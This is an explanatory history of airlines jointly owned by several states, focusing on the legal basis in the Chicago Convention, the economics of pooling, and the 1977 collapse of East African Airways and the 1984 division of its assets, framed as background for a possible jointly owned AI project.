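# Airlines owned jointly by several states: why some broke up, why SAS lasted, and what this suggests for a joint AI project

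## How several states can own one airline

A joint airline is owned by two or more states, directly or through companies based in them, and serves as the official carrier of each. Governments have tried the arrangement several times since the 1940s. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda shared East African Airways until it collapsed in 1977. A group of French-speaking African states ran Air Afrique from 1961 until its liquidation in 2002. Scandinavian Airlines System (SAS), which Danish, Norwegian and Swedish companies founded in 1946, still flies, though the three states no longer own it together. Malaysia and Singapore also shared an airline, as did several Gulf states.

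All of these cases bear on whether states with different interests can keep a shared business going. Proposals for an AI developer jointly owned by several states make this question timely. Airlines are a reasonable place to look for an answer because the partners had money, jobs and national pride at stake, and because most of the ventures have ended.

### Traffic rights and the nationality rule

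A scheduled international air service, such as one from Nairobi to London, needs the permission of every state it flies over or into. This requirement is in Article 6 of the United Nations' *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually known as the Chicago Convention. Article 1 recognises that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace, and Article 7 allows a state to keep foreign aircraft off its domestic routes. Governments have therefore exchanged traffic rights, which are permissions to carry passengers and cargo on given international routes, mostly through bilateral air services agreements.

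*Against all odds! Why the 'three darlings' failed?* (Amankwah-Amoah, 2014), a study of three failed African airlines, follows the transport economist Rigas Doganis in treating bilateral air service agreements as trade agreements between governments, not between airlines. Each government designates one or more airlines to use the rights it has won. A state's flag carrier is the airline it designates and treats as its own.

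A government can normally nominate an airline only if its own nationals substantially own and effectively control that airline, according to *Aircraft*, Sirag-Eldin's 1977 law thesis at McGill University. This condition stops third countries from benefiting from traffic rights without granting any in return. Suppose France lets Ghana's airline fly to Paris every day, and in return Ghana lets a French airline fly to Accra. If American investors owned the Ghanaian airline, they would profit from the French market while France got nothing from the United States in exchange.

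A state without its own airline has traffic rights but no carrier to use them. Amankwah-Amoah, following Doganis, argues that the need to nominate an airline encouraged governments to set one up or keep one going, whatever their traffic. The rules of international aviation therefore give each state a reason to have its own airline, apart from any national feeling.

A joint airline fits these rules badly. If the nationals of three states each own a third of it, no state can show that its own nationals substantially own the company, and a foreign government could refuse it. But Sirag-Eldin pointed out that this restriction comes from the bilateral agreements, not the Chicago Convention, so the two governments that signed an agreement can also relax it. The member states can try to persuade each foreign government to accept the joint airline as the nominee of every member. Alternatively, each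 member can keep a national company that holds the nomination while the members run the flights jointly. Either way, the rights still belong to the states, so a member that leaves takes its own rights with it.

### What the Chicago Convention permits

At the Chicago conference in November 1944, Australia and New Zealand proposed a single international authority that would own the aircraft and run the world's main long-distance routes. Brazil's chief delegate replied that the ownership of aircraft "must continue to be national". The conference rejected the plan, as Sirag-Eldin recounts, but Articles 77 to 79 of the Chicago Convention allow a smaller version of it, in which several states run an airline together.

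Under Article 77 (United Nations text), nothing in the Convention prevents two or more states from "constituting joint air transport operating organizations or international operating agencies", or from pooling their services on any route or in any region. All the Convention's other rules still apply to these arrangements. Article 78 allows the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the body that the Convention set up, to suggest such arrangements to states. Under Article 79, a state may take part through its government or through an airline it designates, which may be wholly or partly state-owned, or private. None of the three articles specifies how the partners should share profits, choose a hub or divide the property if they separate.

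Aircraft registration caused trouble because, under Articles 17 and 18 of the Chicago Convention, an aircraft has the nationality of the state that registers it and cannot be validly registered in two states at once. The registering state certifies that the aircraft is airworthy and licenses its crew. Article 77 left the ICAO Council to decide how these rules apply to an "international operating agency", a term the Convention does not define.

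Sirag-Eldin reports that the Arab League asked the Council about a planned Pan-Arab Airline in 1959 and 1960, and that most of the experts the Council consulted said a single state had to register each aircraft. The Council received a request on behalf of Air Afrique in 1964. In December 1967 it changed its position and accepted that a group of states could keep a joint register, with a common mark on the aircraft in place of a national one. Every member had to accept liability for the whole group's obligations, and the group had to name one state for each aircraft to answer complaints from other governments.

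Sirag-Eldin objected that some state still had to do the inspecting and licensing, so little had changed in practice, and that an aircraft with several nationalities invited disputes over whose courts had jurisdiction. The first objection seems right. The existing joint airlines had in any case found ways to operate with ordinary national registration.

### The economic case for sharing

States share an airline mainly because a long-haul flight costs nearly the same whether full or half empty. A small country may have too few travellers to fill one every day, but several together may have enough.

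The following numbers are invented for illustration. States A, B and C have 70, 50 and 30 passengers a day who want to fly to London. The aircraft has 180 seats, a one-way flight costs $42,000 and the average fare is $350, so a flight needs 120 passengers to break even. A joint service would leave from A, and bringing the 80 passengers from B and C there would cost another $60 each, or $4,800.

| Daily service | Passengers | Revenue | Cost | Result |
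|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 70 | $24,500 | $42,000 | −$17,500 |
| B alone | 50 | $17,500 | $42,000 | −$24,500 |
| C alone | 30 | $10,500 | $42,000 | −$31,500 |
| Joint service from A | 150 | $52,500 | $46,800 | +$5,700 |

Three separate airlines would each need a long-haul aircraft, crews, spare parts and mechanics, even if they flew less often to fill their seats. If A flew every second day, B every third and C every fifth, each flight would carry 140 or 150 people and cover its own cost, but the three airlines together would make only about one flight a day. One aircraft could make all of those flights if the round trip fits inside a day. Aircraft were expensive for new states. A Boeing 707 cost $7.25 million, according to 1967 figures that Sirag-Eldin quotes. Flying less often would also lose passengers who can't wait, since someone who has to be in London on Tuesday will book with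 a foreign airline that flies on Tuesday.

### What the partners still have to divide

The joint service makes money, but it benefits the partners unequally. Partner A has the hub, the airport where the airline concentrates its flights, connections and usually its maintenance, so A's passengers fly direct while the other partners' passengers have to change planes.

If the partners split the $5,700 profit according to traffic, A gets $2,660, B $1,900 and C $1,140. If they split it equally, each gets $1,900. A will therefore prefer the first rule and C the second, while B gets the same amount either way. But the airline's costs are also income for the states where it spends the money. If a quarter of the $42,000 cost of each flight goes on wages, maintenance and services at the hub, A's economy takes in $10,500 a day, nearly twice the whole profit. A government that hosted the workshops could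 therefore accept a smaller share of the profit and still be better off overall.

The headquarters raises the same problem, and the host state's ministers are also close at hand when managers make decisions. Pilots' and engineers' jobs are scarce and well paid, so each member will want its own citizens trained for them. Members also compete over routes, since an aircraft flying to London for A cannot open a service to Bombay for B at the same time. The aircraft must also be registered somewhere, and the work of inspecting them and licensing crews goes with registration.

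Losses are harder to share than profits. When the airline runs short of money, its managers make a capital call, a request that the owners put in more, and a member may well object to paying for a deficit on another member's route. The airline also depends on remittance, the transfer to headquarters of the ticket money that each member's agents collect locally. A government that is short of foreign currency can delay that transfer.

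The bargain can also become less attractive to a member as its traffic grows. At 8 per cent growth a year, A's traffic reaches 120 passengers a day after seven years, enough for A to break even on a daily flight of its own. A's outside option, meaning what it could get by leaving, is then much better, though no one has behaved badly. C, which started with 30 passengers a day, is still far below 120.

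### Three legal forms

States that want only some of these benefits can form a revenue pool instead of a joint airline. Sirag-Eldin quotes a definition from Lemoine, an Air France official, in which the airlines agree to divide the revenue from a service but put in no joint capital, and each keeps its own profits and bears its own losses. Such a pool ends wasteful competition on a route, but each airline must still pay for a fleet.

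Founders have used three legal forms for a joint airline proper. One is the statutory corporation, which legislation creates and in which each government holds a share. This was the usual form in British Africa, where examples included Central African Airways and East African Airways. Central African Airways began in June 1946 under legislation enacted at Salisbury, with Southern Rhodesia holding 50 per cent, Northern Rhodesia 35 per cent and Nyasaland 15 per cent. The nationality rule was probably little obstacle while every owner was a British territory. After independence the owners had different nationalities, and the corporation needed the continuing consent of separate governments.

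A treaty company is created by an agreement between sovereign states. The Yaoundé Treaty of 1961 created Air Afrique as a company registered in every member state, so that each state could treat it as its own airline and use it to exercise its traffic rights. Under the treaty, the aircraft were to be registered jointly or, if that proved impossible, by the company in its own name in the member countries.

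In a consortium, companies run a business together under contract while each keeps its own legal existence. SAS is the standard example. Its three parent companies registered the aircraft in their own countries, splitting each type 3:2:2, with the largest share in Sweden. Sirag-Eldin writes that the consortium obtained "the substance of ownership" while "renouncing the form". Each aircraft therefore had only one nationality, so the ICAO Council did not have to make a ruling.

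The forms also differ in what a member keeps when it leaves. A parent company in a consortium still exists and could in principle start flying again under its own name. A government that leaves a statutory corporation or a treaty company has a claim on some assets and must build a new airline. On paper, the consortium is the easiest of the three to leave, so it is a little surprising that SAS, a consortium, is the one that lasted.

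### The West African Airways Corporation

The early break-up of the West African Airways Corporation (WAAC) shows how little a joint airline could matter compared with independence. Odubayo, in *Legal Regulation of Civil Aviation in Commonwealth Africa*, writes that civil aviation in British West Africa began as a co-operative effort of the colonial administrations. The main product of that effort was WAAC, founded in 1946 and based at Lagos. Nigeria held 68 per cent, the Gold Coast 29.5 per cent, Sierra Leone 2 per cent and the Gambia 0.5 per cent.

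The Gold Coast became independent as Ghana in March 1957. In May 1958, the MP Frank Beswick told the British Parliament that Ghana's wish for a national airline "appears inevitable" and asked what traffic rights the new company would have into the United Kingdom (Hansard, 1958). The minister answered that the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), Britain's state-owned long-haul airline, was still negotiating its part in the venture. Ghana Airways was formed that July. The West African Airways Corporation (WAAC) dissolved at the end of September, and a Nigerian successor took over its Nigerian services the next day.

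Prestige was clearly part of the motive. Amankwah-Amoah writes that Ghana under Kwame Nkrumah wanted an airline free of control by the former colonial powers, and repeats a saying that new African states received three symbols of sovereignty: a flag, an anthem and an airline. In 1962 the British trade magazine *Flight International* remarked that Ghana Airways had never hidden that "prestige comes first, economic considerations second", but this is limited evidence, since it is one magazine's opinion four years after the airline was founded. But Ghana did not break completely with Britain. BOAC took 40 per cent of the new airline's £400,000 capital and lent it twelve staff, including the general manager. Yesterday's Airlines, an aviation history website, suggests BOAC was so willing because the new states might otherwise have gone to Pan Am or KLM.

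Ghana also lost little by leaving. WAAC flew only within Africa and timed its flights to meet BOAC's services to London, so Ghana was not giving up a share in a long-haul fleet, where sharing saves the most. Apart from any concern Nkrumah had for national prestige, Ghana had a practical reason to leave. It now had its own traffic rights to trade and needed an airline it could nominate. Its 29.5 per cent stake in WAAC was too small to satisfy the usual ownership clause, but its 60 per cent stake in Ghana Airways would satisfy it.

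## East African Airways, 1946 to 1977

East African Airways began in the same year as the West African Airways Corporation and in much the same form, but it outlived British rule by thirteen years. Unlike the West African corporation, it had a long-haul fleet, which its smaller members could not easily replace. The airline broke up even though these members had more to lose from a break-up than Ghana did.

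### A colonial corporation

The governors of Britain's East African territories concluded in 1943 that a single enterprise should run civil aviation in the region after the war. An Order in Council of October 1945 created it, and flights began in 1946. Kenya held 67.7 per cent of the £50,000 capital, Uganda 22.6 per cent, Tanganyika 9 per cent and Zanzibar 0.7 per cent. BOAC supplied and flew the first six aircraft, all small Dragon Rapide biplanes. In its first year the airline carried 9,403 passengers and lost £25,483, about half its capital.

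A territory's say in the airline did not depend on the size of its share. Under the Order (The London Gazette, 1945), the heads of the territorial governments sat as an Air Transport Authority, which appointed the airline's chairman and five other board members. Each board member had one vote, and the chairman had a second vote to break ties. The Authority had to meet at least twice a year. The Secretary of State in London decided any matter on which the Authority could not agree.

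Two of the financial rules in The London Gazette concern points that the owners later fought over. Every September the airline had to submit a programme for the coming year, with an estimate of the profit or loss on each service, and the Authority could add or remove services. No government could make the airline fly at a loss unless that government undertook to pay for the loss. This was a sensible constitution for a joint airline, but it relied in the last resort on a British minister with power over all the owners, and no one had that power once the owners were sovereign states.

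The airline grew quickly. It opened a service to London in 1957 and began flying Comet jets on the route in 1960. Revenue rose from £1.1 million in 1950 to £4.3 million in 1960 and £14.9 million in 1968, when the airline carried 422,000 passengers. It made a profit in every year of the 1960s. But it was not very efficient. In a 1969 comparison with six other carriers, its capacity per employee was less than a quarter that of the American airline TWA, the best of the group.

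Ownership changed twice after independence. In 1965 BOAC put in enough capital to take a 53 per cent stake, partly to pay for new aircraft. It sold its stake in 1970, for commercial reasons and because of tension between the member states. The three governments then agreed to hold a third each, hoping to end their recurring quarrels over control. Uganda and Tanzania had to put in more money to reach that share.

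| Period | Kenya | Uganda | Tanganyika and Zanzibar (Tanzania from 1964) | BOAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1946 | 67.7% | 22.6% | 9.7% | none |
| 1965 to 1970 | 32% | 11% | 4% | 53% |
| 1970 to 1977 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | none |

For five years, a British company owned most of an airline that three African states used as their own. A foreign government applying the usual nationality clause could have refused to accept the airline.

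### The 1967 treaty

Julius Nyerere, who led Tanganyika to independence in 1961, had wanted the three countries to form a federation, and had offered to delay his own country's independence so that all three could become independent together. They never federated, but they kept the joint services that the British had set up. In 1967 they reorganised these services under the Treaty for East African Co-operation, which created the East African Community. The Community combined a common market with four jointly owned corporations, for railways, harbours, posts and telecommunications, and airways. UIA's *East African Airways Corporation (EAA)*, an entry in a yearbook of international organisations, also lists a 1967 East African Airways Corporation Act, so the airline had its own statute as well as the treaty.

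The treaty's drafters knew that hosting a corporation was valuable. *Break-up of a community* (Lycett, 1975), an article in the British weekly *The Spectator*, reports that they redistributed the headquarters among the three capitals. The harbours corporation went to Dar es Salaam and the posts corporation to Kampala. The Community's secretariat was in Arusha, in northern Tanzania. But Nairobi kept the railways and the airline. The harbours head office brought Tanzania some clerical and managerial jobs, but no aircraft, workshops or passengers.

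The rule about surplus money predated the treaty. In the early 1960s, ministers from the three territories agreed that each regional corporation should send its net cash surplus to headquarters, which would use it for running costs and development across the region. This made sense for an airline, which might need the money from ticket sales in Kampala to buy a jet engine. But each government had to let cash leave the country and trust the others to spend it fairly.

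The East African Authority, which consisted of the three presidents, made the final decisions. It succeeded the governors' Authority of 1945 but, unlike that body, had no Secretary of State above it.

### Nairobi and Kilimanjaro

Nairobi had been the airline's centre from the start, and each new investment there made it harder to move the centre elsewhere. The airline shifted its scheduled flights to the city's new Embakasi airport in 1958. It also worked with the local council on staff housing next to the airport and opened training centres in Nairobi for cabin crew and sales staff. Dar es Salaam and Entebbe were secondary hubs. Some Comet services to London stopped at one or the other, so the other partners had long-haul flights too, but most of the wages and maintenance work stayed in Kenya.

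Tanzania responded by building an international airport near Mount Kilimanjaro. The New York Times reported in December 1976 that it "remains all but unused", because foreign airlines and East African Airways itself kept flying to Nairobi. *How Kenya snatched Kenya Airways from under Uganda, Tanzania noses*, an article in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, quotes that report and adds that the airport saw more grazing cows than aircraft. Tanzanians took the airport's failure as proof that the Community favoured Kenya. Kenyans answered that extra flights would not help if nobody wanted to go there.

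The Kenyan answer is a little too easy. Airlines fly to places where their passengers can change planes, and a new airport has no connections until some airline provides them. East African Airways was the obvious one to do it. However, splitting its long-haul flights between two airports about an hour apart by air would have left the aircraft emptier and cost all three owners money. The 1945 Order had contained a workable rule for this, which would have given Tanzania its flights if it paid for the loss. Tanzania's own policy didn't help either. The Standard points out that Nyerere's government was wary of tourism as a carrier of Western values, even though it had an empty airport beside the country's most famous mountain.

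### Long-haul routes or internal ones

The owners also disagreed about the airline's purpose. The Standard reports that the Kenyans in the company wanted large aircraft for the most profitable international routes, while Uganda and Tanzania wanted the airline to concentrate on shorter internal flights and accused Kenya of putting profit before self-reliance.

The airline's founding rules give the partners some support. The 1945 Order required the corporation to develop air services "within the East African Territories", as far as economy allowed, but not to London. In March 1975 the fleet still looked mainly regional, with four long-haul VC10s and twelve DC-3s, Fokker Friendships and DC-9s for shorter routes. But the number of aircraft understates how much the airline spent on long-haul planes. It ordered its first three VC10s in 1965 for £11 million, 220 times its starting capital.

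Kenya's best argument was that the airline needed its international routes to stay in business. Its partners were in effect asking for fewer of the flights that paid for the ones they wanted. The argument was financially strong, but a government in Dar es Salaam had more to consider than the airline's accounts. A DC-3 to a remote town with bad roads was a public service even if it lost money, while a profitable flight from Nairobi to London mostly filled Kenyan hotels. After 1970 Tanzania and Uganda also together owned two-thirds of the airline, so they carried most of the risk on jets that flew mainly from Nairobi.

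### Jobs and Africanisation

Africanisation, the replacement of European managers and skilled staff by Africans after independence, was slow at first. The airline's internal staff survey of 1960 shows that all the flight crew were European men. Africans made up 44 per cent of the workforce, nearly all in junior ground jobs, and the airline employed one African woman.

By 1965 the African share had dropped to 34 per cent. The airline was expanding fast, and the management, still mostly British, insisted on qualified recruits whatever their origin, but few Africans had had the chance to qualify. A pilot needed ten to twelve years of flying experience to captain a Comet, so a training scheme started around independence could not produce many captains before the 1970s. Among flight and cabin crew there were about six Europeans for every African.

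The figures then changed quickly, and in 1970 Africans were 75 per cent of the 5,060 employees. The airline and the three governments paid for much of the training. In 1963 eight African apprentices were training as engineers at Air India's maintenance base, and at the end of 1967 the airline and governments had 25 Africans learning to fly at one school in the United States and nine in Britain. Fourteen pilots qualified as captains in 1974. The first African chairman, the former Tanzanian minister Abdullah Fundikira, and the first African managing director, Wilson Kyobe, both took office in 1965. Political connections counted in appointments at that level, which is unlikely to have improved the management, but the airline stayed profitable for several years afterwards.

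None of this seems to have brought the airline down. The three states shared the jobs equally, and the training was good enough to provide much of the staff for the three national airlines that followed. Some distrust of African staff persisted, even among African politicians. Lycett recalls that Charles Njonjo, Kenya's Attorney-General, once said he would not fly behind an African pilot without checking the man's record.

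Sharing the jobs equally, however, meant that some citizens of each state worked where another state's government could act against them. Lycett writes that after a railway workshop in Nairobi dismissed 56 Tanzanians, Tanzania sent home 74 Kenyans who worked for the same corporation. The airline had about 250 Tanzanians working at its Nairobi headquarters when it closed.

### How withheld ticket money stopped the airline

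After a decade of profits, the airline made a loss in 1971. Charter companies were taking passengers on all its routes, and local banks had withdrawn their credit, which made it hard to buy spare parts. Fuel became much more expensive a few years later. A generation afterwards, Flight International blamed competition from European airlines as well as politics.

The surviving accounts for these years are hard to trust. They show revenue falling from £14.9 million in 1968 to £4.7 million in 1973, while the number of passengers rose from 422,000 to 554,000. That would mean revenue per passenger fell from £35 to less than £9, which is not believable for an airline still flying to London. The 1973 figure probably leaves out a large part of the business. The airline was clearly in trouble by then, but it is uncertain how much.

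The failure of remittances from Tanzania and Uganda made a weak business insolvent. Suppose a traveller in Dar es Salaam buys a ticket to London. The local office takes the fare in Tanzanian shillings, pays its own bills, and owes the rest to Nairobi. Headquarters has to pay for the aircraft, the spare parts, the fuel and the landing fees in Europe. The three states had replaced their common currency with national ones in the mid-1960s, so the transfer also uses Tanzania's foreign exchange. If the government blocks the transfer, headquarters still has to pay for the passenger's flight, but without the money it is owed from the fare.

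A month at such an airline might look like this. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars, and the remittances are net of local costs in Tanzania and Uganda.

| | Remittances paid | Remittances withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in Kenya and overseas | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Remittances from Tanzania and Uganda | 0.7 | 0 |
| Headquarters' costs | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Change in cash at headquarters | +0.1 | −0.6 |

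After ten months without remittances, this airline has earned a profit of $1 million on paper, but its headquarters is $6 million short of cash because $7 million is still in Dar es Salaam and Kampala. Headquarters can borrow to cover the shortfall only as long as the banks believe the money will arrive.

According to The Standard, banks refused to give East African Airways new credit unless Uganda and Tanzania released the money from ticket sales. Some employees went unpaid. The airline cancelled flights, particularly those to Uganda and Tanzania, which must have made the two governments even less willing to pay.

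Uganda and Tanzania withheld money from their own airline partly because they were short of foreign currency and partly to gain bargaining power. They could not move the hub or the headquarters, but they controlled the cash in their own ticket offices. Fossey-Warren (2021), in *Economic and Political Causes of the Collapse of the East African Community*, a Durham University student project that draws on 1970s radio broadcasts and American diplomatic cables, also found that each state grew reluctant to fund the Community's corporations because it did not know what the others would pay. As in a bank run, the more likely a collapse looked, the more sense it made to hold back, because money sent to Nairobi would be lost if the airline failed.

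The other corporations had the same trouble. Lycett wrote in August 1975 that transferring funds was the Community's biggest problem. The month before, 300 Tanzanian railwaymen in Kenya learned they would not be paid, because Dar es Salaam owed the railway headquarters in Nairobi more than £1 million.

### The presidents stop meeting

These disputes could have been settled. Tanzania might, for instance, have released the ticket money in return for a few weekly flights to Kilimanjaro. But such a deal had to be made by people who could speak for a whole government, and only the three presidents could.

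In January 1971 Idi Amin overthrew Uganda's president, Milton Obote, a friend of Nyerere's. Nyerere gave Obote refuge and refused to recognise the new government. Only Nyerere, as chairman, could call a meeting of the Authority, and it never met again, as Fossey-Warren recounts. Amin also had reasons to be hostile, especially after September 1972, when Obote's supporters launched an attempt from Tanzania to overthrow him.

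People at the time disagreed about how much it mattered that the Authority had stopped meeting. In 1973 the Community's secretary-general told American diplomats that the lapse was useful, because officials could take decisions without waiting for the presidents. One of the diplomats replied, in effect, that an organisation whose governments were "barely on speaking terms" had no promising future. The secretary-general was right for a while. The airline flew for six years after the Authority's last meeting, and in 1974 officials settled at least one serious crisis over the corporations without it. But neither an airline manager in Nairobi nor the secretary-general could order the Tanzanian treasury to send money.

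The worst quarrel was between Tanzania and Kenya, whose presidents still met, so Nyerere's refusal to sit with Amin is only part of the explanation. A photograph in The Standard shows Nyerere with Jomo Kenyatta at Port Reitz airport in April 1975, when Nyerere was calling for top-level talks. By then Kenya may not have wanted a settlement. Fossey-Warren found American reports from late 1974 saying that support for the Community had almost disappeared within the three governments, especially Kenya's. In 1975 Njonjo told the Kenyan parliament, "We should break up the (East African) Community".

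### January and February 1977

By the start of 1977 the member states were already preparing to separate. Uganda had set up its own carrier, Uganda Airlines, by decree (Government of Uganda, 1976), and the East African railway had closed in August 1976. The joint airline had hired managers from the Irish carrier Aer Lingus in mid-1976, but they could do little about unpaid remittances.

*East African Airways Folds* (1977), a report in the American news digest Facts On File, describes how quickly the airline collapsed in its last weeks. On 18 January Kenya told Tanzania and Uganda to pay what they owed by the next day, or "Kenya will not be responsible for the consequences". Kenya put the debt at about $6 million. No treasury could find that much foreign currency in a day, so the warning looks more like notice that Kenya was leaving than a serious attempt to collect the money.

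The airline's board met on 31 January. It promised to help ticket holders transfer to other airlines and to make every effort to pay staff and creditors. The same day, Kenya suspended all sporting events with Tanzania because a Tanzanian press statement had called Kenya's rulers "hyenas" who were trying to break up the airline. On 2 February the airline cancelled all its scheduled flights because it could no longer pay for fuel, landing fees or wages. The next day Kenyan government sources indicated that Kenya would start its own airline with leased aircraft, although the company, Kenya Airways, had existed since January.

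Nyerere closed the border with Kenya that month, and Tanzania seized Kenyan trucks, cars and private planes. In April Tanzania set up Air Tanzania, the last of the three national airlines to be formed. The Community ended later that year, when its members could not agree on an interim budget. The owners did not settle who would get the joint airline's property and who would pay its debts until 1984.

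### What the airline owed

Facts On File gave an estimate of $10.8 million for those debts when the airline was grounded. But another reported figure, for the debt at liquidation, is $120 million, with the Kenyan government as one of the main creditors.

The smaller number may cover only the urgent bills, and the larger one everything the airline owed, including loans for aircraft and advances from governments. But a total of $120 million seems too high. The first three VC10s had cost about $31 million when new, and the airline's best year, 1968, brought in roughly $40 million. Few lenders would have let a company with its record owe three times its peak revenue, and the local banks had cut off its credit in 1971. The larger number was possibly in Kenyan shillings, though this is only a guess. In 1977, 120 million shillings was worth about $14 million, which is much closer to the smaller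 number. The more plausible figure for the shortage that stopped the flights is $10.8 million.

There is also some doubt about what Kenya's $6 million claim was for. The Standard describes the money as ticket revenue that the partners had kept, while Facts On File describes it as their share of operating costs. The difference affects who was to blame, because a state that keeps ticket money is holding the airline's cash, whereas a state that doesn't pay a contribution is refusing to put more of its own money into a failing business. Either way, $6 million would have covered only a little over half of the estimated debt. Prompt payment in earlier years would have helped much more, because the airline might then have kept its credit.

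### Who broke up the airline?

Kenya blamed its partners for not paying. Its foreign minister attributed the collapse of the Community mainly to Nyerere's refusal to call a meeting of the Authority, which he said had left the Community's problems to cripple it gradually. A Kenyan government statement in late 1976 accused Tanzania of having "declared war on those it perceives as capitalists". Kenyans also increasingly saw the other two members as a burden on a business that Kenya could run better alone.

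Nyerere believed Kenya had broken up the Community piece by piece. He told the New York Times that Kenya had closed the railway headquarters on its own authority, seized ships on Lake Victoria and finally grounded the airline. He argued that Kenya had inherited most of the colonial-era investment and had then treated the joint corporations as its own property. He also said that a union could not last if one partner had people "hostile to cooperation" in strategic positions, almost certainly meaning Kenya.

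There is good evidence for both accounts. The withheld money and the missing meetings are well documented, and Tanzania had a large part in both. But Njonjo had publicly urged a break-up in 1975, Kenya Airways existed before the last joint flight, and Kenyan ministers reportedly drank champagne when the Community ended. Kenya also lost least, since it had the hub, the headquarters and most of the traffic, and Kenya Airways became the region's main international airline. Flight International reported a general feeling in East Africa, especially in Tanzania, that Kenya had gained most from the collapse. That does not prove Kenya caused it, and Uganda was the first member to set up its own airline.

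Historians have often looked for deeper causes, such as the inequality between Kenya and its partners and the conflict between Kenyan capitalism and Tanzanian socialism. The inequality made the partners fear what the economist Arthur Hazlewood, as quoted by Fossey-Warren, called an "imposed federation". Both causes help explain what the members quarrelled about, but they explain less well why the airline failed when it did. Kenya's formal dominance was greatest in the early 1960s, when it owned about two-thirds of the shares and the airline was making money. The owners equalised their shares in 1970, and the airline began losing money the next year. Tanzania adopted its socialist programme, the Arusha Declaration, in 1967, the year of the treaty, and the airline's best year for revenue came after that.

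Fossey-Warren attributes the Community's collapse to neglect, with each government enjoying its benefits and none accepting responsibility for maintaining it. This fits the airline fairly well, since a few million dollars paid on time might have kept it flying. It may understate Kenya's responsibility, though, since by 1975 at least one powerful minister there wanted the Community to end. It also leaves out charter competition and more expensive fuel, which would have hurt any airline in the 1970s and required even a single owner to put in money. East African Airways needed three governments to do so at the same time, and their presidents never met to discuss it after January 1971.

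## Dividing the property of East African Airways, 1977 to 1984

When East African Airways stopped flying in early 1977, its three owners had no agreed rule for dividing the airline's property, so each kept whatever was on its own territory. Kenya had the headquarters, the main workshops and the training centres. Tanzania and Uganda had the airline's local offices and the ticket money they had not sent to Nairobi. The aircraft could be moved, and the governments were competing for them before the last flight.

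### The race for the aircraft

Besides its VC10s, the airline had three DC-9s, four Fokker Friendships and five old DC-3s. According to Owaahh's *the birth of an airline*, a Kenyan blog post based partly on the memoirs of former intelligence officer Bart Kibati, Tanzania tried to keep four aircraft at Dar es Salaam in January 1977 by refusing them fuel. One of them, Captain John Kiniti's DC-9, already had full tanks. Kiniti persuaded the ground staff to siphon some of its fuel into two Friendships, and all three aircraft left for Nairobi while the senior airport officials were at a football match. The other DC-9 stayed behind because it needed more fuel than Kiniti could spare.

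The story is probably embellished. The blog dates it to 1976 in one place and January 1977 in another, and Yesterday's Airlines repeats it from the blog, so there is only one source. But it fits where the aircraft ended up. Kenya Airways began with the DC-9 and the two Friendships from Dar es Salaam. Air Tanzania began with the DC-9 left behind and two other Friendships, according to Yesterday's Airlines' *Giraffe Survivor*.

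Each state had one of the three DC-9s on its register, but registration did not decide who got an aircraft. Kenya's DC-9 was stuck in Dar es Salaam, while Kenya held the Tanzanian and Ugandan ones. The two new airlines treated the DC-9 in Dar es Salaam as leased from Kenya Airways to Air Tanzania. This probably suited both sides. Air Tanzania needed Kenya, as the registering state, to certify the aircraft as airworthy. Kenya could not get the aircraft back, but by leasing it, Air Tanzania at least acknowledged Kenya's claim. Uganda apparently got none of the jets.

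### Creditors with a prior claim

Airlines usually buy aircraft on credit, and if the borrower stops paying, a lender with security over an aircraft can take it before the owners divide the airline's property. British creditors took the four VC10s, the largest aircraft in the fleet, and the Royal Air Force later bought them. Owaahh says the creditor was the Export Credits Guarantee Department, a British government body that insures exporters against unpaid bills. In the list of debts that the three governments agreed in 1984, the creditor is instead the manufacturer, British Aircraft Corporation. Both may be right if the department had insured the manufacturer's loan.

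Kenya was an owner of the airline, its host state and also its creditor. Owaahh reports that the Kenyan government technically repossessed the aircraft and other property in Nairobi in return for that debt. This gave Kenya a legal reason to keep property it already held.

The governments had also guaranteed some of the airline's loans. A paper the Kenyan government presented to parliament proposed guaranteeing one-third of a debt of about K£3.5 million to British Aircraft Corporation, and called the airline a "self-financing and viable undertaking". Another, *Sessional paper no 10 of 1970* (1970), dealt with a guarantee of American credits for the three DC-9s.

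The World Bank had stronger guarantees for its loans to the Community's railways, harbours and posts. These were joint and several, so each government was liable for the whole debt if the others did not pay. When the Bank tried to rely on them, Kenya and Tanzania accepted that they were legally liable but would pay only their own shares, according to memoranda from 1976 in the World Bank Group Archives' *East African Community* file. The Bank suspended its lending to the corporations until the three finance ministers agreed in May on fixed contributions.

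Former employees were in a much weaker position. On 1 March 1977 a British MP asked the government to restrict the three states' traffic rights because they had not met their obligations to the airline's staff. The minister, Clinton Davis, refused. He said any claims "would appear to lie against that company" rather than directly against its owners (Hansard, 1977), but the company was insolvent.

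### Umbricht's mediation

In January 1978 the three governments chose the Swiss diplomat Victor Umbricht to help them divide the Community's property and debts (World Bank, *Announcement of East African Community Countries Name Mediator on January 13, 1978*, 1978). He had joined the World Bank's staff in 1953. The Bank had a direct interest in a settlement because the corporations owed it $163 million, about half of their long-term debt.

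Two years later, on 5 February 1980, Umbricht told the Bank's president, Robert McNamara, that people had underestimated the task. The antagonism among the governments was "huge", according to the note of their meeting in the World Bank Group Archives. Even drawing up a list of assets had been very hard because there were no records. Kenya was reluctant to co-operate because it had kept most of the property, but Umbricht had obtained information about it from outside and thought he knew more than the governments realised. He thought Kenya held too much, Uganda far too little and Tanzania probably slightly too much. He rejected Tanzania's claim for compensation for the economic damage caused by the break-up. He expected all three governments to attack his report, and McNamara promised him someone to help with the negotiations.

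Umbricht produced reports in March and December 1980 and gathered more facts in 1981. His final proposals, in *Consolidated Report of the Mediator* (1981), filled 159 pages, with more than 200 pages of appendices. The governments negotiated over them until 1984. Tanzanian troops had overthrown Idi Amin in 1979 and Milton Obote had returned to power in Uganda, which probably helped because Nyerere was now willing to deal with Uganda's president.

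### The 42:32:26 formula

Nyerere, Obote and Kenya's president, Daniel arap Moi, signed the Mediation Agreement at Arusha on 14 May 1984. The Parliament of Uganda's *East African Community Mediation Agreement Bill, 2024* (2024) reprints the full text. The agreement covered the airline, the other three corporations, their subsidiaries and the Community's general services in a single settlement. No government received a separate share of the airline, although each had owned a third of it.

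The calculation began with the net assets in each state, meaning all assets there minus current liabilities (bills due within a year). Long-term loans and pension funds were handled separately. Each corporation had its own cut-off date, which for the airline was 15 February 1977. The governments converted shillings into dollars at the rate of 30 June 1977. The agreement gives only a total for each state, based on Umbricht's findings, so it does not show the value of individual assets such as the airline's workshops or the DC-9 in Dar es Salaam.

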